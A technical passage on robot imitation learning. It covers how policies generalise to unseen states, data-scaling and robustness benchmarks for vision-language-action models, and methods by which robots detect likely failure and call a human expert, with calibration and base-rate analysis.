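Pomerleau's shifted camera images put his van at most 12.5 centimetres from a position in the training set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert's steering changes by at most 8 degrees per metre of offset and the policy's by at most 12, and that the policy is wrong by 0.5 degrees at the nearest training position. The error then grows by at most 20 degrees per metre, so at 12.5 centimetres it is at most 0.5 + 20 × 0.125 = 3 degrees. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 degree would require a training position within 2.5 centimetres. At one metre from the nearest training position, the bound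 is 20.5 degrees, which is too loose to be useful.

This is a worst case, in which the policy steers further one way as the expert steers the other. If the policy has learned the expert's rule of 8 degrees per metre, its error at one metre from the nearest label is still 0.5 degrees. A policy that learns the right pattern can therefore have a much smaller error than the bound.

Relying on close labels alone takes far more labels when many things vary at once, because each small cell needs a label and the number of cells grows quickly. The bound also covers only a single decision. Simchowitz and colleagues used their pair of machines to show that small errors can grow over a run even when the policy is smooth.

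### Where a nearby label misleads

A gripper should keep moving down when it is one millimetre above a cup and stop when it touches the cup. The expert's action changes so abruptly over that millimetre that L* is very large. A policy that changes gradually will output an action in between, and may press on the cup or close too early.

A small action error can do great damage near a cliff edge. Steering 3 degrees wrong is harmless in the middle of a wide road but may send a car over the edge of a narrow one. The bound limits only the error, so the damage still depends on whether the robot can recover.

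The argument also fails when two scenes look alike but need different actions. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran into this with a low-cost robot arm. The operator typically waited about 2.8 seconds before moving at the start of each demonstration, so the recordings paired nearly identical images of a resting arm with two labels, first "stay still" and then "go". One of the four kinds of policy Cowling trained, Diffusion Policy, produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. It failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle seconds from the demonstrations and retrained it, it failed to start in 15 of 150.

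Plenty of data for a state doesn't guarantee success there. Every demonstration began with the arm at rest, so this was probably the best-covered state in the dataset, yet one policy didn't always start moving from it. Two other policies always did, despite training on the same idle seconds at the start of the demonstrations, and Cowling can't fully explain the difference.

### From 12 to 200 demonstrations

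Cowling's main experiment measured how the four policies improved with more demonstrations of one task. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The ten test arrangements were new but lay within the area that the demonstrations covered, so the data included fairly similar arrangements.

ACT and Diffusion Policy learned to control the arm from these demonstrations alone. SmolVLA and π0.5 are VLAs that had already trained on recordings from other robots. The table gives success rates, with Diffusion Policy trained on the trimmed demonstrations. Each rate comes from 40 attempts, except Diffusion Policy's, which come from 20 to 50.

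| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

ACT's improvement fits the smoothness argument. On a flat table, going from 12 to 100 demonstrations cuts the average distance between a new ball position and the nearest demonstrated one by a factor of about 2.9. ACT's median miss on its first grasp, measured in the wrist camera's image, shrank from 74 pixels to 18, a factor of about four.

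With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts and ACT in one. Pretraining evidently let π0.5 cope with much larger gaps between demonstrations. By 100 demonstrations, ACT's data was dense enough that π0.5 no longer had an advantage. From 25 demonstrations on, π0.5 nearly always got its gripper to the ball, and it failed mostly by losing the ball or knocking it away, because small errors matter during contact.

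The flat right-hand side of the table is harder to interpret because Cowling kept the length of training fixed. A policy with 200 demonstrations was therefore trained on each image about 17 times less often than one with 12, and longer training might have raised the later figures. How π0.5 was adapted to the arm mattered even more. A method that adjusted only 0.07% of the model's weights succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, compared with 130 of 200 for the version in the table.

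Cowling also tested some policies twice on the same ten arrangements. The outcome changed in 40 of the 120 comparisons, even though the policy was identical. A policy therefore often has some chance of succeeding and some chance of failing in the same state, so one success in a new state is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

### More places or more repetitions

More demonstrations in one room fill the gaps between ball positions but provide no examples of other rooms. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) was an early large study of varying the rooms too. For two tasks, pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its mat, the team used handheld grippers to record up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on various portions of this data and tested them in eight new places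 with new objects.

The gap between the policies' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, and with 32 places the benefit levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place. The team then collected data for two more tasks in the same way. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials, with five trials in each of the eight new places.

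The last few per cent seem to take much more data. For the mouse task, the team predicted that raising the score from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 places, about 37 times as many as they had. When situations have a heavy tail with a = 2, the missing mass shrinks at about the same rate as the predicted gap to a perfect score, though the match may be a coincidence.

Variety was not enough without pretraining. The part of the policy that processed camera images had already learned from a large collection of ordinary pictures. When the team trained that part from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. A network that picks out objects and their outlines can treat two kitchens as similar even when most of their pixels differ. In terms of the bound, pretraining changes which states count as close neighbours.

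Later work extended these results to many more places and tasks. *π0.5* (2025) compares models trained on data from 3 to 104 locations, with the same number of distinct samples for each model. Performance in new rooms generally improved with more locations. On these tasks, the model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model whose training data included the test rooms.

π0.5 needed its other training data to achieve this. The team had about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled two-armed robots in homes, and added recordings from other kinds of robot and material from the web. Performance dropped considerably when they left out the other robots. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to tidying, but made the robot worse at picking out kinds of object that the robot data lacked. A model can learn from captioned pictures what a colander looks like, even if no robot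 in its data has ever lifted one.

By 2026, Xiaomi had collected over 100,000 hours of recordings from more than 1,700 environments, also with handheld grippers. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that success in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25% to 75% as the company increased the training data. A larger share of the recordings presumably also includes more places, so the improvement could come from variety, quantity, or both.

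*π0.7* (2026), a paper on a newer model from Physical Intelligence, separates the effect of the data's variety from the effect of its amount. The team trained one version of the model without the 20% of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the version without the most varied data did much worse on short tasks it had not trained on.

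### New homes and new tasks

The π0.5 team also tested their model in three real homes that were not in its data. The robot put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, which often took two to five minutes per task. The team ran ten trials per task, scored them by the share of steps completed, and found that the robot succeeded consistently in each home. Even ten complete successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles in some places, and it struggled when its arm hid the spill it was meant to wipe up.

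π0.7 went further by attempting tasks for which the team had deliberately collected no data, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. In another test, it followed sequences of three to six instructions in 14 scenarios, spread over four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had no data from.

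The shirt-folding test is the most detailed. The team had folding data from small, light arms but none from a pair of heavy industrial ones. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold a shirt with the heavy arms. Ten experienced human operators, who also knew the small arms but had never folded a shirt with the heavy ones, made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (Thirty attempts can give 80.0% or 83.3% but not 80.6%, so either the count or the percentage must be slightly wrong.) With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could be from about 63% to 90%, so the close match is partly luck.

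π0.7 also gripped the cloth differently on the new robot. The operators who recorded the original data often tilted the gripper, while π0.7 held the heavier gripper vertically, which suited those arms better. It was doing more than replaying recorded movements.

A sceptic can reply that the new tasks recombine familiar ones. The model had folded shirts with one robot and done other jobs with the second. Physical Intelligence's web announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team later searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material in a public dataset. The robot made a few false starts and did part of the task when given only the overall instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

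The π0.7 team accept much of this. They write that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much varied data, and that it may be "remixing" skills it already has. They add that this makes little practical difference to someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, which seems right as long as the data contains every skill the task needs. But remixing can't supply a missing skill, so a robot that has never met a certain kind of latch may find the cupboard and reach for the door, yet be unable to open it.

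### Changing one thing at a time

Home tests change many things at once, so they can't show which changes matter. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven features of a simulated benchmark one at a time. Most of the models it tested succeeded in over 85% of the standard tasks. The table gives success rates for two VLAs from this group, π0 and a version of OpenVLA-OFT. The last column is for OpenVLA-OFT after further training on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied scenes.

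| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.6% | – |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |

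These two models coped fairly well with new lighting and backgrounds, partly because they also had a wrist camera, whose close-up view changed less. Models that relied on the main camera alone often lost more than half their success rate under new lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. Real robots can also tolerate dimmer light. In Cowling's tests at about half the brightness of the demonstrations, ACT trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts.

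The layout figures average the effects of two changes. Several models did nearly as well as before when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects to the scene, but much worse when they moved the object the robot was supposed to pick up. These models seem to have partly learned where the object usually was instead of how to find it.

Some models coped with new wording because the words had little effect on their actions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with a blank instruction as with a normal one. When Fei and colleagues told models to pick up a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object. Newer models are better at following changed instructions. π0.7 could follow an instruction to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish tub, the reverse of what its training data showed.

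Moving the camera caused much larger drops, though some of the moves were large. The camera could end up twice as far away or move as much as 75 degrees around the scene. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) attributes the problem to models that work directly from flat images without knowing where the camera is. After the camera moves, the centre of the image corresponds to a different place on the table. The new image may closely resemble a training image that needs a different arm movement, so a robot that follows the label from that training image will reach to the wrong place.

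Newer models can still have this weakness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the model w²VLA on the same benchmark. New lighting, backgrounds and image noise each lowered its success rate by less than 2 percentage points. Changes in layout lowered it by 21.3 points, and a new camera position reduced it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

Varied training largely solves the camera problem. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% in Fei and colleagues' experiment. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a model trained on real demonstrations from five camera positions that also worked with cameras in new positions, and even with one that a person held and moved during the task. More labels would do little to prevent most of the remaining failures, which happened when the target was at the edge of the image, the robot blocked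 its own view, or the movement was beyond the arm's reach.

Even after varied training, the robot succeeded only 30.3% of the time when its arm started in an unusual pose. The simulator set the pose in these tests, but a robot can also get into an unusual pose through its own mistakes. DAgger collects labels in the poses a robot reaches this way, so it may help more here than varied demonstrations do, though Fei and colleagues did not test it.

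Real deployments also change several things at once. When Fei and colleagues combined pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT generally did worse than the separate effects would predict. A new home with a different camera height and dimmer light may therefore be harder than the rows of the table suggest.

### Which unseen states do policies absorb?

Current policies usually work under new lighting, backgrounds and clutter if they have a wrist camera or broad pretraining. They also handle target positions between those in the demonstrations, and the best ones can tidy new rooms that contain familiar kinds of furniture and objects. New combinations of known skills succeed 60–80% of the time, which is far from reliable.

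Policies often fail when a change alters which movement is needed, as with a displaced target, an unusual arm pose, or a new camera position that training did not prepare them for. They also have trouble with unfamiliar mechanisms and objects they can't see. Whether a policy fails depends only partly on whether the robot's own errors or changes in the world produced the state. An odd arm pose often results from the robot's own errors, while a new type of latch is a change in the world, and both can cause trouble.

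Unseen states also account for a larger share of failures as the robot gets better in familiar ones. Suppose that 5% of runs contain something new, and that the robot succeeds in 70% of those and 95% of the rest. It then fails in 6.25% of all runs, and only about a quarter of those failures involve anything new, so the team would gain more from improving the robot in familiar states. If they cut the failure rate in familiar states to 0.1% and change nothing else, the robot fails in about 1.6% of runs, and 94% of those failures involve something new.

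## Can a robot recognise an unfamiliar state and get help in time?

A robot doesn't need to have learned the right action for every unfamiliar state if it can detect that something is wrong and hand control to someone who knows what to do. With human-gated takeover, a person has to watch the robot constantly to notice trouble. In *robot-gated* collection, the robot computes a warning signal at every step and calls the expert when the signal crosses a threshold. The expert's actions become training data, as in other forms of DAgger, and the signal can still serve as an alarm after deployment.

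### Disagreement among policies

One such signal is disagreement among several policies trained on the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five networks learn to steer a car. Near the centre of the lane, where they have many labels, they choose 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees. On an unfamiliar road, with no labels to make them agree, they choose −8, −3, 1, 6 and 9 degrees. The mean of 1 degree looks unremarkable, but the standard deviation is 6.1 degrees, so a threshold of 1 degree on the standard deviation would trigger a call for help.

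*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the robot act only when its mean action is close to the expert's and this spread is small. The method is meant to keep the robot out of danger while it learns. It saved no labelling in the paper's experiments, because checking closeness takes an expert action at every step. In separate tests of the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, closeness alone let the policy act in scattered and often dangerous regions where it agreed with the expert by chance. Requiring a small spread kept it near labelled states.

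The method assumes that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, since experts tend to avoid danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger to finish the task.

Disagreement can also reduce the amount of labelling needed. In *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023), the robot finishes its run, the states it visited are ranked by disagreement, and the expert labels only the top 10% to 40%. The method measures disagreement by switching off random parts of a single network and comparing the resulting actions, which avoids training many networks. On a simulated running robot, labelling 10% of the states worked about as well as labelling all of them, though both policies fell short of the expert. In a car-racing game, labelling the top 20% produced a policy that could complete a lap in all five repetitions,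 compared with two out of five for a random 20%. When 40% of the states were labelled, choosing them at random worked just as well.

The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of runs, and nobody protects the robot during those runs. If the networks agree on a wrong action, nobody labels the state and the next policy repeats the mistake, a problem that ordinary DAgger doesn't have. Haridas and colleagues occasionally saw such confident errors, and they suspect that they also occurred in one experiment where 30 of 50 rounds failed in much the same way.

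### Adding the chance of success

A robot that feeds someone has to bring the spoon close to the person's mouth on every run, so the state is familiar, but a small error there matters a good deal. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines disagreement with an estimate of risk. It trains another network to predict the policy's chance of completing the task from the current state, and defines risk as one minus this prediction. The robot calls for help when either signal is high. It takes control back once its own action is close to the human's and the risk is well below the level that triggers a call. The user sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that 1% of visited states exceed it.

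The table gives results for a simulated arm that threads a ring over a peg. The success rates are for the trained policy working alone, over 100 runs.

| Training method | Success alone | Interventions per run | Human actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | – | – |
| HG-DAgger (human decides) | 57% | 1.5 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 0.9 | 44 |
| ThriftyDAgger without disagreement | 49% | 0.8 | 35 |
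| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49% | 1.0 | 8 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger but required about twice as many human actions per run. The extra data may explain part of its higher success rate. Fewer interruptions still help when each one is disruptive, as when one person supervises several robots. In a study with ten people, each supervising three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, with slightly fewer human actions under ThriftyDAgger. Participants using ThriftyDAgger also had time to play a memory game between interruptions.

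When the robot could still call for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 test runs. A person supplied about a fifth of the actions, so the success rate measures the robot and its helper together. In a cable-routing task on a real surgical robot, the policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help, with the person supplying an average of only 1.5 actions per run.

### When good plans disagree

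Disagreement between networks is misleading if a task has more than one good solution. At a familiar fork in the road, some networks may steer left and others right, so the spread is large even though both turns have plenty of labels. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses a diffusion policy instead of comparing networks. The policy learns by corrupting the expert's action sequences with random noise and predicting how to undo the corruption. In use, the robot generates a plan, corrupts it in the same way, and measures the policy's error in undoing the corruption. This error is the policy's own training loss, and it should be low for any plan that resembles the demonstrations, whether it goes left or right. The robot asks for help when the loss exceeds a threshold, usually the 99th percentile of its training values. In most tasks, the loss must exceed the threshold twice in a row.

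Lee and colleagues trained policies to succeed about half the time. They then ran 100 simulated runs per task to check whether the robot's calls for help matched its failures. In the table, "caught" is the share of failed runs in which the robot asked for help, and "false" is the share of successful runs in which it asked.

| Task | Diffusion loss: caught / false | Disagreement: caught / false | Disagreement and risk: caught / false |
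|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% / 23% | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% / 18% | 22% / 73% | 26% / 69% |

(The charger figures in the last two columns are doubtful, because the overall accuracy that Lee and colleagues report for them doesn't fit with the two rates.)

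The two pushing experts rotated the object in opposite directions, so the networks disagreed even on the training data. This probably raised the threshold so far that their disagreement during real trouble no longer exceeded it. With diffusion loss, the robot caught every failure but also asked for help in nearly half of its successful runs.

Every method used the same number of expert demonstrations. In simulation, the final camera-based policies trained with diffusion loss succeeded in 79% to 94% of runs, compared with 49% to 85% for behaviour cloning. Policies trained with disagreement often did worse than behaviour cloning. On a real arm, success rose from 12 to 16 of 20 attempts at stacking and from 16 to 19 of 20 at loading bread into a toaster, though either gain could be due to chance.

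### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold for asking for help catches more failures but wastes more of the expert's time. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose what share of failures to catch and automatically adjusts the threshold to match. When the robot asks for help, it shows its plan, and the expert can approve it or supply a better one. If the robot was told to fetch a yellow bolt and plans to pick up a red one, the expert can also save the plan as a correct response to a request for the red bolt.

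A robot that asks only when it is uncertain gets no feedback on its confident mistakes. Luijkx and colleagues therefore make it also ask at random in 5% to 20% of cases, and estimate statistically how many of the remaining unchecked plans were wrong. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, the program caught 89.9% of errors, against a target of 90%. Without the statistical estimate it caught 62.8%, because most of the feedback came from uncertain cases and the uncertainty threshold for asking ended up too high. Based on their figures, the program that met the target also queried about 45% of the correct answers, averaged over training.

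On a real assembly task, a person took 3.7 seconds to approve a plan and 7.0 seconds to supply a new one. Including the time for the robot to move and the scene to be reset, the totals were about 37 and 40 seconds, so approving a plan instead of supplying one mostly saved human effort.

### Alarms for general-purpose policies

VLAs often complete unfamiliar tasks, so an alarm that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure would go off far too often. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on successful and failed runs to produce a failure score from the VLA's internal features, the numbers the model computes just before it produces an action. Scoring takes less than a millisecond. Checking for failure by comparing ten sampled actions makes π0 about 1.5 times slower, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) had to use recorded runs to test rival methods that use 32 samples, because those methods were too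 slow to run live.

SAFE's accuracy is measured by *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four simulated set-ups, one version of SAFE reached 81% on tasks it had trained on and 78% on new ones. The best alternative reached 74% on new tasks, and measures based on the model's confidence in its own output reached 54% to 62%.

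A detector with an AUC of 78% can still miss most failures or raise many false alarms. If the scores of failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 2% of successful runs would catch only about 17% of failures. A threshold that caught 95% of failures would flag about 71% of successful runs.

Warning time matters as much as accuracy. SAFE could raise alarms early in a failing run, possibly before the point at which human annotators judged that the robot needed help. But in some of its examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Lee and colleagues show how much the choice of signal can affect warning time, using one run per method on the charger task. With diffusion loss, the robot called for help at 9.1 seconds, as the charger began to slip. With disagreement and risk, it called at 14.7 seconds,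 after dropping the charger. With disagreement alone, it had not called by the 25-second limit.

Knowing what had gone wrong would also help an operator. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests how accurately its method identifies the type of failure at the first alarm. One version was right 54% of the time on real-robot tasks from training and 22% of the time on new tasks, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

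### One real alarm in 22

Even a very good alarm is mostly wrong when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a dangerous unfamiliar state, that the alarm detects 95% of these, and that it goes off in 2% of the other runs. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 contain the dangerous state, and the alarm catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and the alarm goes off in 1,998 of them.

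Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about one in 22. If each alarm takes a minute to check, an operator spends about 22 minutes for every real problem found. Detecting every real problem would only raise the share of real alarms to about one in 21. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half.

A larger share of alarms are false when failures are rare, so tests on policies that fail half the time understate the problem. On the stacking task, diffusion loss flagged 88% of failures and 23% of successful runs, so about four in five alarms were real at a 50% failure rate. If the policy improved until it failed in 1% of runs, and those two rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 27 would be real. An operator who sees mostly false alarms may stop checking them closely.

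The 2% in the example applies to whole runs. If the alarm had a separate 2% chance of going off at each of 100 steps, 87% of safe runs would contain at least one false alarm.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. In its simplest form, one records the highest failure score in each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these values. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during a run, since scores may rise at difficult moments even in successful runs.

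The guarantee covers only false alarms in successful runs, as *Foresight* (2026) states for its own detector. It doesn't cover how many failures the alarm will catch or how early. An alarm that went off in a random 5% of runs would also satisfy it.

The new run must also be *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning roughly that it could have swapped places with any of them. A new kitchen or a worn gripper breaks this condition. If scores follow a bell curve and a new kitchen raises them all by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 5% false alarms gives 26%. If the new conditions lower the scores of failing runs, the alarm misses more failures. Retraining the policy also changes the scores, so each round of DAgger needs a new calibration.

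SAFE and *FailureSpot* (2026) both calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones, where the formal guarantee no longer applies. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calls its error level approximate because it omits the correction for a finite number of calibration runs. With 20 runs in the simple method above, omitting that correction would raise the error rate from a nominal 5% to 9.5%.

### The theory of asking for help

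Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a learner can ask for help less and less often without making disasters much more likely. Their learner weights candidate models of the demonstrator by how well each has predicted the demonstrator so far. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives that action, and the leftover probability is its chance of asking the demonstrator for help.

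Suppose one leading model gives a 70% chance of steering left and 30% of steering right, while another gives 20% and 80%. The learner uses the lowest value for each action, so it steers left 20% of the time, steers right 30% of the time, and asks for help the other 50%. It asks less often as the models come to agree. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the learner never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. An event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control therefore stays unlikely.

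This result needs no resets and no assumptions about the environment, but the demonstrator's true policy must be on the list from the start. In a simulation with about half a million candidate policies, the learner recommended restaurants to clients who would leave for good if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in 20 repetitions. Keeping a list of every policy a large neural network could represent is not practical.

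Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the learner a mentor and score it by the product of its chances of avoiding an irreparable mistake at each step. A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding such a mistake at each step gets through 10,000 steps without one only about once in 22,000 attempts. A low average error is therefore not enough, and the total risk across all steps has to shrink.

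The learner has to infer what is safe in states where it hasn't asked for help. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in a similar state is almost as safe as the right one, with a loss of at most L times the distance between the two states. They show that this assumption alone is not enough. Their proof divides the states into many small sections, each with its own right action. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the learner never asks in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. A wrong action never carries a risk above 1 in 20,000, but the learner's chance of getting through all the steps is only about 1 in 80,000, while the mentor would be certain to get through.

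Asking works if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm follows the candidate policies that have best matched the mentor, and occasionally asks at random to check how well they match. It also asks when the current state is far from every state in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, while the distance check limits the harm from each one. Both the added risk and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks go to zero as the number of steps grows.

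The robot's questions to its mentor may become rarer only very slowly. If n numbers describe the state, the proven upper limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n + 2)) over T steps, ignoring logarithms. Halving that limit takes 64 times as many steps if one number describes the state, and 2⁵⁴ times as many with the 13 numbers for a robot arm and one object. The actual share may be lower, and a good description of the state may need fewer numbers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real robot will soon stop needing its mentor.

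### When help comes too late

In both theories, the expert answers every question immediately and the answer takes effect in the same step. With a real robot, the alarm has to go off, the operator has to understand the scene, and the correction has to work before the damage happens. A laundry robot with a tangled shirt can hold still for several minutes, but a car at 25 metres per second travels about 140 metres if the alarm takes half a second and the operator takes five. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which deals with fast-moving systems, builds on a set-up that avoids this delay by having the expert supply an action at every step, which requires the expert's constant attention.

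If help can't arrive in time, the robot needs a safe state that it can reach and hold by itself. An arm above an empty table can just stop, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over, and a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger. An arm holding a hot pan may have to put it down first, which requires the skill that may be failing.

Operators may also be busy. In Hoque and colleagues' study, each robot spent an average of 26 of the 350 time steps waiting, with only three robots per person. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots has five operators and each call takes two minutes. If each robot calls once an hour, the operators are busy two-thirds of the time. But if a power cut makes all 100 robots call at once, the last one waits 38 minutes for an operator.

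An alarm based on unfamiliarity won't help if a dangerous state looks like a safe one. If a tree trunk is just outside a drone's view, the networks may agree and the loss may stay low. The same can happen to a car after traffic rules change. Random checks can catch such mistakes, but slowly. If a confident mistake affects one run in 1,000 and a person checks a random 10% of runs, finding one takes 10,000 runs on average.
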